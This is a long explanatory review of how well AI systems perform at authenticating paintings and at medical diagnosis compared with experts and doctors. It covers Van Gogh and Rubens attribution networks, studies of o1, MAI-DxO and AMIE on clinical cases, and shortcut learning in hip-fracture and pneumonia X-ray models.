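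The German dealer Otto Wacker sold more than 30 fake Van Goghs in the early twentieth century, and many of them entered the standard catalogue by the Van Gogh expert Jacob de la Faille (Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues, 2023, *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*). Wolfgang Beltracchi forged modern painters such as Max Ernst until his arrest in 2010. Investigators have identified only 14 of his roughly 300 forgeries, according to *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Boccuzzo, Meyer and Schaerf, 2024).

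An essay from CODART, a network for curators of Dutch and Flemish art, argues that the method itself has a weakness, because a comparison is only as good as the works someone chooses for it. Experts have also become reluctant to commit themselves. *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* (Holland, 2026) reports that they fear lawsuits and embarrassment, and that the Warhol and Haring foundations no longer authenticate works. With fewer experts willing to give an opinion, owners have a reason to turn to software.

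### An early attempt with Pollock

In 1999 Taylor, Micolich and Jonas reported in *Nature* that Jackson Pollock's drip paintings are fractal, meaning that their patterns look statistically similar at different magnifications. They laid a grid over a photograph, counted the boxes that contained paint, and repeated the count with smaller boxes. If the count N is proportional to L^(−D), where L is the box width, then D is the fractal dimension. It equals 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a surface that paint covers completely.

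After a group of small drip paintings was discovered in the 2000s, Taylor tested several for the Pollock-Krasner Foundation and found that they did not fit Pollock's pattern. Jones-Smith and Mathur argued in *Nature* in 2006 that the boxes covered too narrow a range of sizes to establish a fractal, and they showed that a crude sketch of their own met the published criteria. Taylor's group rejected the criticism. Chemists later found pigments in some of the paintings that were not available in Pollock's lifetime, so the verdict on those was probably right even if the test was unsound. The sketch was the more damaging point, because a test of authorship is worth little until it has been tried on other people's work, preferably in the same style.

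### From a photograph to a percentage

Current programs learn their own features. Developers collect photographs of accepted works by the artist and, for comparison, works by other people. They cut each photograph into square patches and train a network on them, with the same kind of penalty used to train networks on mammograms. To judge a new painting, the program scores every patch and usually averages the scores.

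Patches help because painters leave few paintings, and a few hundred works yield many thousands of patches. Small patches also make the network rely on brushwork rather than subject matter. In *Art Authentication with Vision Transformers*, Schaerf, Popovici and Postma (2023) divided each large photograph into a four-by-four grid and added one square cropped from the whole image to capture some of the composition. They kept all the patches from each painting together in either the training set or the test set.

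The method still needs a large body of accepted work. *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human-Robot Collaborative Paintings* (2026) notes that commercial systems depend on extensive catalogues, which contemporary and emerging artists usually lack. *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings* (2026) reports that drawings have had less attention than oil paintings, and attributes the accuracies above 90% in this field to datasets with thousands of images per artist.

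### Why the contrast set matters most

Schaerf and colleagues studied the attribution of Van Gogh's work, using 654 images of authentic paintings. Their first contrast set had 600 works by painters of his time with related styles, such as Cézanne and Toulouse-Lautrec, and 69 copies, imitations and forgeries. They compared several networks, including EfficientNet, which builds its classification from local features, and the Swin Transformer, which can also connect distant parts of a patch. They trained each network on 20 random splits of the paintings and averaged the results.

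On this mixed set, EfficientNet classified 92.5% of paintings correctly. It accepted almost half of the imitations as genuine, but this had little effect on the overall figure because only about one contrast picture in ten was an imitation. These errors occurred even though the researchers had given each imitation ten times the weight of another painter's work when training the networks. They then dropped the other painters and built a second contrast set from 137 imitations, about half of them newly gathered from auction records.

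| Network and contrast set | Van Goghs accepted | Other painters rejected | Imitations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, mixed set | 95.4% | 97.5% | 52.7% |
| Swin-Tiny, mixed set | 91.2% | 95.4% | 52.6% |
| EfficientNet, imitations only | 95.6% | none in set | 73.2% |
| Swin-Tiny, imitations only | 87.5% | none in set | 84.2% |

With only imitations as the contrast set, the smaller Swin network reached an overall accuracy of 85.8%, against 84.3% for EfficientNet. That gap is well within the variation between splits, so the choice of network probably matters less than the choice of contrast set. A network trained to separate Van Gogh from Cézanne can rely on obvious differences and does not need to learn the finer ones that separate Van Gogh from his imitators.

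Some of the jump from 53% to 84% may have occurred because the test imitations changed along with the training imitations. Most of the new ones came from catalogues that openly described them as "after" Van Gogh, and such pictures may be easier to reject than ones painted to fool a buyer. Two of the new "imitations" were labelled "attributed to Vincent van Gogh", which in auction catalogues usually means that the house thinks the work probably is by him. The better network was also stricter, and as a result it rejected one genuine painting in eight.

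Known forgeries are scarce, so Ostmeyer and colleagues tried using image generators to make more. They started with 126 Van Goghs, 212 works by similar artists and only 19 forgeries, 11 from Wacker and 8 by the former forger John Myatt, then added generated pictures in Van Gogh's style in batches of 30. With 30 Stable Diffusion images in the contrast set, a larger Swin network detected 86.6% of the human forgeries, up from 71.0%, while still accepting 96% of the originals.

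In a harder version of the experiment, the network trained on no human forgeries. It caught 26.9% of the human forgeries in testing when trained without the synthetic pictures and 66.0% when trained with them. This result is more convincing because, in the first version, Wacker and Myatt forgeries could appear in both training and testing, so the network could have learned those two forgers' habits. The harder version rules that out and resembles the usual situation for a lesser-known painter, whose work has no known forgeries.

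Both results rest on very few paintings. With 17% of the data held back, each test contained about three forgeries, and the researchers averaged over ten splits of the same 19 forgeries. When they added two kinds of synthetic picture at once, the figure fell from 86.6% back to 74.2%, which looks more like noise than evidence about forgery. The general finding held with a second network and with Modigliani and Raphael. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (2026) takes up the same idea.

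### Rubens and Rembrandt

In the newest studies, researchers have tried to choose harder comparisons. In *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution*, Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on works by Rubens and by painters close to him, including Van Dyck and Jordaens, and combined the networks' scores. They scaled the photographs so that each patch covered a square of canvas about ten centimetres on a side. The method classified about 85% of the test paintings correctly.

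The test set had 14 paintings, so 85% accuracy means 12 were classified correctly. With so few paintings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%. A program that called every picture a Rubens would have scored 64%, since nine were. The contrast set included a few paintings of uncertain authorship that some scholars attribute to Rubens. Labelling those "not Rubens" trains the networks to reject disputed paintings, which are the kind a client would bring.

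Two examples show how the researchers handle disagreement. The networks accepted *Samson and Delilah*, a disputed painting in London's National Gallery, as a Rubens, with a score of 0.65 against a cut-off of 0.61. They rejected *Head of a Young Man*, which most scholars attribute to Rubens, with a score of 0.43. Afifi and colleagues explained that the head is an early, quiet study of a single figure, while the training pictures were mostly crowded scenes from Rubens's maturity. They did not conclude that the scholars were wrong. Their explanation is sensible, but they could give the same kind of explanation for any other accepted painting that the networks rejected.

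*Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on knowing when to abstain. It compares Rembrandt with similar artists, such as teachers and pupils, and reports 95.8% accuracy on the cases where its program was highly confident. The program also marks the areas of a painting that influenced its score, so a specialist can check them. The accuracy figure is useful only together with the share of cases that reached this level of confidence, and contested paintings seem likely to fall below it.

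### The de Brécy Tondo

The best-known public dispute is over a round painting of the Virgin and Child. Its owner, the collector Winward, became convinced that it was by Raphael, who painted the *Sistine Madonna*, while most experts thought it was a Victorian copy. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he set up the de Brécy Trust shortly before his death in 1997 so that researchers could keep studying his pictures.

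In January 2023, Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford and colleagues announced that facial-recognition software had found the faces in the two paintings identical. The university headlined the announcement *Mystery portrait is “undoubtedly” Raphael masterpiece, according to new scientific analysis*. The Art Newspaper (2023) reported that the two Madonnas were 97% similar and that Old Master scholars rejected the attribution. The scholars had good reason to, whoever painted the Tondo, because a copyist sets out to reproduce the face, and a match is therefore to be expected from a copy as well as from an original.

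The Swiss company Art Recognition then ran its own program and got an 85% probability that the painting was not by Raphael. Ugail built a second program that analyzes the whole picture. In Bradford Council's *Exhibition of painting undoubtedly a Raphael extended*, he says this program confirmed the Tondo as most likely by Raphael, and that the technology could work alongside experts.

Art Recognition replied in *Raphael* that Bradford had trained this second program on 49 images, while Art Recognition had used more than 100, and that Bradford's contrast set had no imitations of Raphael's Madonnas. The reply comes from a competitor, but it fits what happened with Van Gogh, since a network trained without imitations has little basis for rejecting one. Art Recognition also published its Raphael images so that others could check them, which is more than most companies in this business have done.

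### Samson, a lute player and two Saint Francises

The National Gallery bought *Samson and Delilah* in 1980 for $5.4 million, then one of the highest prices ever paid for a painting at auction. In 2021 the company Art Recognition put the probability that someone other than Rubens painted it at 91.78%, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Peter Paul Rubens Really Paint 'Samson and Delilah'?* reports. Cascone writes in Artnet News that the company compared the painting with 148 uncontested works and repeated the analysis to be sure.

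Elgammal and Finnefrock (2021), in *Is AI really ready to solve the problems*, found the percentages "oddly precise" for a method that nobody had published in a peer-reviewed journal. The two, who develop technical methods for attribution themselves, pointed out that Rubens's assistants often worked on the same canvas as he did, which a single score for the whole picture cannot reflect. They also warned that a network may respond to the camera or the image compression instead of the brushwork. A similar problem occurs in medical software.

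In *Research confirms that Samson and Delilah is a Rubens*, the gallery's director, Finaldi (2025), cited new art-historical and technical research in favour of the attribution. The campaign site In Rubens' Name disputes that research in *The National Gallery’s ‘Samson and Delilah’*, uses the 91% figure in its open letter, and demands the public debate that it says the gallery promised in 1997. The networks of Afifi and colleagues classify the picture as a Rubens, so two programs now give conflicting results for it, as two did for the Tondo.

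Art Recognition has since disputed other accepted attributions. In September 2025 it estimated an almost 86% chance that Caravaggio painted a version of *The Lute Player* from Badminton House in England, which scholars had long called a copy. It also judged, with less certainty, that a version most scholars accept as Caravaggio's is probably a copy. In February 2026 its tests indicated that Jan van Eyck did not paint two nearly identical pictures of Saint Francis that museums in Philadelphia and Turin show as his. Digi24's *Autenticitatea picturilor lui Van Eyck, puse la îndoială de o analiză AI* gives the results as 91% and 86% negative.

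Till-Holger Borchert, a leading Van Eyck scholar, said that the results surprised him but supported colleagues who think both pictures came from the workshop. Critics replied that damage and restoration may have affected the brushwork. In the program's defense, the company said that the *Arnolfini Portrait* in London scored 89% positive, but this is reassuring only if the program had not trained on that painting. Van Eyck's work is also hard for any such program to attribute because so few of his paintings survive.

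Scholars also object to the method itself. The art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that others must be able to repeat an analysis on the same data, and that painters sometimes change their style. Angelamaria Aceto of the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford welcomed imaging and pigment analysis but refused to let a program replace a critical eye. Carina Popovici, who runs Art Recognition, conceded that the company does not know for certain how its models produce their results, and she wants them to be one tool among several. In one success, the company gave a disputed Van Gogh in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and conventional research also found it genuine.

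### Who pays for the verdict

Art Recognition tested the Tondo on its own initiative. The university researchers who disagreed with the company were studying a painting owned by a trust whose founder believed it was genuine. Afifi and colleagues say they carried out their Rubens project "entirely in the interests of Art Discovery", the company that employs one of them. Two of the three researchers on the Van Gogh study gave Art Recognition as their affiliation. It is unclear who, if anyone, paid for the tests of *Samson and Delilah*, *The Lute Player* and the two Saint Francises.

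None of this makes a result wrong, and mammography software has the same problem when its developers test it themselves. The market adds a further bias. Holland reports that Art Recognition's customers often include people hoping to sell paintings they have inherited. Such owners have every reason to publish a favourable score and can withhold an unfavourable one. Even if the program is accurate and honestly run, the certificates that buyers see would therefore include too many false positives.

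In late 2024 a Swiss auction house used the company's scores to support the sale of three works, including a watercolour ostensibly by Marianne von Werefkin. According to Popovici, there was little other evidence for that attribution.

### What a 90% verdict is worth

Suppose a program is right 90% of the time on genuine and false works alike, and 200 of 1,000 candidates are genuine. The program accepts 180 of the genuine works and 80 of the 800 false ones, so its verdict of "genuine" is right 180 times out of 260, or 69%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are genuine, it accepts 9 genuine works and 99 false ones, and the verdict is right 8% of the time. The same effect makes most alarms in cancer screening false. With the Swin network's error rates on Van Gogh's imitators, the 69% falls to 58% and the 8% to 5%.

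The share of genuine works depends on where the paintings come from. Among paintings found in attics, it is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in five, at least for famous names. If 95% of a museum's Rubenses are genuine, however, then for every 1,000 paintings the same program rejects 95 of the 950 genuine works and 45 of the 50 false ones, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes.

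The percentage on a company's certificate doesn't include this adjustment. Schaerf and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues trained their networks on roughly equal amounts of genuine and false material, so at best such a score is the probability for a painting drawn from a group in which half are genuine. If Art Recognition's 91.78% against *Samson and Delilah* is a probability of that kind, it means odds of about 11 to 1 against Rubens. Someone who was 95% sure of the attribution beforehand, or 19 to 1 in favour, should then be about 63% sure, and someone with no prior opinion should be about 8% sure.

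A painting's score is an average of many patch scores, and it is not necessarily the probability that the artist painted the work. In the Rubens study, the cut-off was 0.61, so a painting that scored 0.60 counted as not by Rubens, even though a 60% probability would make him the more likely painter. Developers can test whether nine in ten paintings that score 0.9 are genuine, but they need many paintings whose authorship is certain. The Rembrandt researchers say they calibrated their program thoroughly.

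### Labels borrowed from the experts

Certainty about which training paintings are authentic nearly always comes from connoisseurs. Schaerf and colleagues took their authentic Van Goghs from de la Faille's catalogue, which once included Wacker's fakes, and removed works that experts now question. A network trained on that catalogue in 1928 would have learned to attribute Wacker's fakes to Van Gogh, and its test would have counted every Wacker it rejected as an error. Similarly, a network trained on the accepted Vermeers of 1940 would have learned from the forged *Supper at Emmaus*.

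Boccuzzo and colleagues trained a program to distinguish Beltracchi's paintings from those of 11 artists he had forged. They used 1,334 paintings and assumed that some of those labelled authentic were his. The program chose correctly among the 12 painters about 77% of the time on validation images, and in each of ten splits of the data it flagged between 13 and 21 supposedly genuine paintings as possible Beltracchis. Some of these may be undiscovered forgeries and others mistakes by the program. The labels cannot be used to tell which are which, so somebody would have to analyse the paint or the provenance.

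A program can still become more accurate than the experts it learns from. Goldberg's equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, and a network trained on hundreds of mostly correct attributions might likewise correct a few wrong ones. But Goldberg could check his equations against a diagnosis that did not come from those clinicians. Authentication software needs an equivalent check, using works such as forgeries exposed by a confession or a pigment, and genuine paintings with unbroken ownership records.

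None of these studies tested connoisseurs and the program on the same proven forgeries, so the claim that software authenticates paintings better than connoisseurs is unproven. A fair test would be hard to arrange because specialists already know the famous fakes by sight. One solution is to commission new imitations from skilled painters, mix them with little-published genuine works, and show the program and the connoisseurs the same photographs. Connoisseurs normally examine the painting itself, so a second round should let them do that.

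### Telling human art from generated images

Researchers have made that kind of direct comparison for a different question, whether a person or an image generator made a picture. The correct answers are easy to establish because the researchers can generate the images themselves. Ha and colleagues (2024) collected human art in seven styles, produced matching images with five generators, and gave them to five automatic detectors, 180 crowdworkers, more than 4,000 professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting generated work.

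Ha and colleagues reported that the best program, a commercial detector from the company Hive, and the 13 experienced artists both did very well but made different mistakes. Small deliberate changes to an image could mislead the program, while the artists more often mistook human work for AI-generated images. The researchers recommended using both together. Langlotz made the same argument for lung scans, and here a measured difference in errors supports it.

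A detector's accuracy also depends on which generators' images it was trained on. When Ostmeyer and colleagues trained their larger Swin network without any synthetic pictures, it detected 1.4% of the fake Van Goghs made with Stable Diffusion. Training on images from a different type of generator raised the rate only to 6.2%, while including 30 Stable Diffusion images in the contrast set raised it to 96.4%. A detector that works well now may therefore miss nearly all fakes from a new generator until its developers retrain it.

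## Language models against doctors on written cases

Each program in the image studies does one job, such as scoring a mammogram. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it doesn't need a separate version for each disease. To test one on diagnosis, researchers give it a written description of a patient and ask for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, or for a plan of tests and treatment. Graders, usually doctors, then compare the answer with what the patient turned out to have.

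Scoring a list of possible diagnoses is less strict than scoring a yes-or-no answer. On one common scale, the Bond score, a list earns 5 points if it contains the exact diagnosis and 0 if nothing on it comes close, and researchers usually count a 4 or a 5 as correct. Wrong entries don't lower the score, so a longer list can only help. Most of these tests also include few or no healthy people, so they have no good equivalent of specificity.

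### Published cases and short vignettes

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) is the broadest study, from a group based at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series. Most of them used o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and had replaced it well before the paper came out.

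The hardest material was 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), a series of diagnostic puzzles that researchers have used to test medical software since the 1950s. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. An earlier study had scored doctors on 101 of the cases, and the model beat them both at ranking the correct diagnosis first and at including it in the top ten. It chose the correct next test in 87.5% of 136 cases.

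Three further experiments compared the model with doctors who had answered the same vignettes in earlier studies.

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4, an older model | Doctors without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on 20 teaching cases, perfect scores | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending physicians), 16 of 72 (residents) |
| Managing five patients, median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
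| Diagnosing six unpublished cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The management result is the most convincing of the three, although it rests on only five cases. The model's estimated lead over the doctors was 48 points, with a margin of error from 38 to 59. The doctors' scores come from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial of 92 practising physicians. The doctors in the table could use ordinary references and internet searches but no language model. Those in the trial who had GPT-4 scored 41%.

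The reasoning scores are weaker evidence than they seem because they measure how fully a written answer documents its logic, which favors a model that spells everything out over a doctor who writes brief notes. On those cases, the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Chance could just about explain its lead over the doctors on the six unpublished cases.

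In a fifth experiment, the model estimated the probability of disease before and after a test result. It did about as well as GPT-4, while the estimates of 553 clinicians varied much more widely. According to the paper's abstract, the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments, but some of these results do not support so strong a claim.

### Emergency patients at three points in care

The sixth experiment in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, used real patients' records. The researchers picked patients at random from two weeks of emergency visits that had ended in admission to a general ward or intensive care. They copied each patient's record as it stood when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission. OpenAI's o1 and two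 attending physicians in internal medicine each read the same text and listed up to five diagnoses.

The two physicians had only the record to work from and could not see the patient, ask questions or order tests. The preprint's methods section does not mention whether they could look anything up.

To hide who had written each list, a second language model expanded the abbreviations and the researchers put all the lists into one format. Two other physicians, who had already established the final diagnoses from the complete records, then graded the lists. Asked whether a person or a program had written each one, one physician answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The final paper covers 76 patients.

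| Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

At the first assessment, this works out to 51 patients for the model against 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission, when the model was only two patients ahead of the better physician. The panel was very small, and both physicians were internists. An emergency physician might have done better with a nurse's note and vital signs.

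The choice of patients also limits the result. The sample included only patients ill enough to stay in hospital, but much of an emergency doctor's skill is in working out who can safely go home.

### Paying for every test

In the case conferences, the model received all the relevant findings at once. A doctor has to ask for them, and each test costs money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, all at Microsoft, 2025) adapts 304 NEJM cases to work this way. A participant starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case and releases only what the participant requests. If the participant orders a test that the real doctors never ran, this model invents a plausible result, because a refusal could reveal which tests matter. A third model grades the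 final diagnosis.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who debate before each step. One keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and another objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

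| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors spent about $14,900 per correct diagnosis, compared with about $3,000 for the cheaper version of MAI-DxO. The best doctor got only 41% of cases right. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, while the programs' figures cover all 304. The programs tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

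The study's rules explain some of the gap between the models and the doctors. The doctors were 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and every other online source of medical information, because a search could turn up the published case or an AI-written summary of it. That is a fair precaution, but a family doctor facing one of these patients would look things up, phone a colleague and probably refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and they ask whether the right comparison is a whole hospital team, which they didn't test.

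They also acknowledge that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms. A program that favours rare diseases would do well on these cases but badly in a clinic, where most coughs have a minor cause.

### Conversations with actors and patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients directly, so no clinician writes up the case first. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), AMIE and primary care doctors consulted with actors playing 149 scenarios. The doctors had to use text chat, which the researchers admit was unfamiliar to them as a way to hold consultations. Later AMIE papers describe the program's diagnoses in that test as better than the doctors', but the unfamiliar format makes the comparison hard to interpret.

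*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 real patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic while a physician watched live. The analysis covers the 98 who then saw a doctor. Eight weeks later, reviewers read the charts to establish each patient's final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, among its top three in 75%, and first in 56%.

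Graders also compared AMIE's lists and plans with the doctors' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two are equal. The blinding was also less effective than in the emergency study. Graders guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, or 59% of all cases.

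The doctors in this study could use any resource, including the medical record, a physical examination and a transcript of the AMIE chat, though in about a quarter of the surveys they returned they had not had a chance to read the transcript. AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues rightly argue that this favoured the doctors, but doctors who read the transcript may have adopted a diagnosis from AMIE's list. No test ever confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the study could have judged AMIE against a diagnosis that AMIE itself had suggested. Accuracy stayed high among the 46 patients with a confirming test, which suggests that the effect was not large.

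The clinic's patients were also easier cases than patients in general, because the study excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint and anyone whom triage staff had sent to emergency care. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat, although one corrected AMIE when it referred to a past operation as a future one.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest version of AMIE, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in spoken video calls with actors playing patients in 100 scenarios. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of them, against 77% for ten primary care doctors who also consulted by video. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 98% of scenarios and among the doctors' in 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors could see and hear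 the patients but had to keep their own cameras off, because AMIE had no face to show. The actors still tended to favour the doctors on rapport, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### From words to images

A written case already includes someone's interpretation of the scan, so it doesn't test whether a model can read the scan. Brodeur and colleagues caution that existing studies suggest the same models are more limited with anything other than text.

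*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a benchmark that compares general-purpose models with readers ranging from first-year residents to senior radiologists. It argues that the usual image collections contain too many common conditions and so make the task look easier than it is, and it instead uses complex cases of the kind that separate novices from experts. The results can show what level of training a model's performance matches, for example between a trainee and a consultant. They cannot give an error rate for ordinary scans, because the cases were deliberately chosen to be hard.

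Nagda and colleagues compared words and pictures more directly by running video and text-only versions of AMIE on the same 100 scenarios. The two versions' diagnoses were about equally accurate, so AMIE's diagnostic skill seems to have come mostly from what the actors told it. Video improved its scores for observation and physical examination, where the video version also beat the doctors by 74% to 47%, partly because the doctors tended to ask questions instead of having the actor perform a manoeuvre.

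In separate tests on short clips, AMIE scored 88% on recognising behaviour that signals pain, 29% on mood and expression, 24% on tremors and 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes that can indicate a neurological problem. In one consultation about the right knee, an actor moved the left knee instead, and AMIE did not notice. The 91% may therefore be too high for patients whose diagnosis depends on a sign that an actor cannot fake.

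### Whether the models had seen the answers

Language models train on enormous collections of text, and NEJM's cases have been in print for years. If a model's training data included a case and its solution, which researchers call contamination, a correct answer may be recall instead of reasoning. Outsiders can't simply check for this because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, as Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

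Brodeur and colleagues compared cases from before and after the date when o1-preview's training data ended. The model's answers included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison used 109 earlier cases and only 34 later ones, so it could have missed even a true drop of 20 points. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey told the Science Media Centre that contamination (the model having seen test cases in training) was unlikely but could not be ruled out, and that only a prospective study could settle the question.

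Memorisation may have added a few points to the NEJM scores, but other results make it a poor explanation for the models' success as a whole. Nori and colleagues hid their 56 newest cases from the developers until the methods were final. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. The six vignettes have been kept unpublished to prevent memorisation. The Boston emergency records are private hospital files, so o1 is very unlikely to have been trained on them, and it still outperformed both physicians.

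### What a written case leaves out

The person who writes up a case decides which details matter, and a published NEJM case leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. Brodeur and colleagues agree that this may make models look better than they would be in practice. Their emergency experiment addressed the problem by using the notes as staff had left them. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (KIOS, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*).

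That answer is only partly convincing, because the notes also contain clinicians' judgement. The first record included the triage nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the last included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan. The two physicians read the same text, so this gave the model no unfair advantage over them, but its 82% at admission came after several professionals had already worked on the patient. However, the model's lead was widest at triage, when others had done the least thinking. Rodman also conceded that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of a month-long hospital stay.

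Diagnosis is also only one part of a doctor's work. Carneiro objected to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", since its task was to offer a second opinion on paper. In the paper, Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. Arjun Manrai, another senior researcher, told NPR that nobody involved thinks the findings support replacing doctors. The researchers and most of the outside experts want prospective trials.

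In comments to the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a different problem. The paper gives no breakdown of the patients the model misdiagnosed, so the errors could be concentrated among the elderly, people who speak little English or people with unusual symptoms. The emergency sample is too small to rule this out. At triage the model missed the diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients. If 15 of them had been over 80, the model would have missed about five of those 15 at its average rate. Missing eight would mean failing more than half, but in a group that small it could easily be chance.

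## Tests of why systems fail

A high score on a test set shows how often a program is right, but not which features of the images it relies on. To find out, researchers keep the program fixed, change something about the test, and see whether the score holds. They may use images from another hospital or scanner, limit the test to one group of patients, hide part of the image, or remove it entirely. A program that recognises fractures should do about as well on X-rays from an unfamiliar machine. If its score collapses, it was probably relying on something particular to images from the original machine. Hospitals differ in many ways at once, so the few experiments that change only one thing are the most convincing.

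### Hip fractures and hospital routine

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) traced how a program comes to depend on one. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. They trained the program on 17,587 images and tested it on 5,970.

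The researchers first tested what else the network's features could predict from the images. The features predicted all 19 other facts they tried, five about the patient and 14 about hospital routine. They identified the scanner model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), and they predicted whether the doctor had marked the order "priority" (AUC 0.79) about as well as they predicted the fracture itself (AUC 0.78).

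Most of these facts were also associated with fracture. For example, a doctor who suspects a broken hip is likely to order the X-ray urgently. A network can therefore improve its fracture predictions during training by picking up traces of an urgent order.

Badgeley and colleagues then removed the association by comparing the same 207 fracture images from the test set with healthy images chosen to resemble them in more and more respects. The sensitivities and specificities below come from the 2018 preprint of the same title by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues.

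| Healthy images matched to the fracture images on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| All patient traits | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Patient traits and hospital routine | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

Sensitivity barely changes because the fracture images are the same in every row, but false alarms rise from 49 of 209 healthy images to 128 of 204. The program did no better than chance when the healthy patients had come through the hospital the same way as the injured ones.

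The test is still fair after matching, because a reader who can see the break doesn't need to know the patient's circumstances. Some programs evidently can detect it. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment with a hip-fracture program by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer facts to match on. Their own network was weak by comparison, and a network that can't detect the fracture line has little to use except shortcuts. It shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, used features learned from everyday photographs, and had only 572 fracture images to learn from.

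A shortcut can still predict well at the hospital where the program learned it, but the hospital already has the information behind it. Facts about hospital routine predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the image did not improve on that. A doctor who knows that the patient fell and treats the program's score as separate evidence may count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the two sources as though they were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 from a model that allowed for the overlap.

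### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and the hospital of origin

Many of the same researchers had already found the problem across hospitals. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

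The 0.931 was misleading even apart from the Indiana result. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Pooling them raised the figure because Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than any NIH patient would have scored 0.861. Networks can tell the hospitals apart, since one trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

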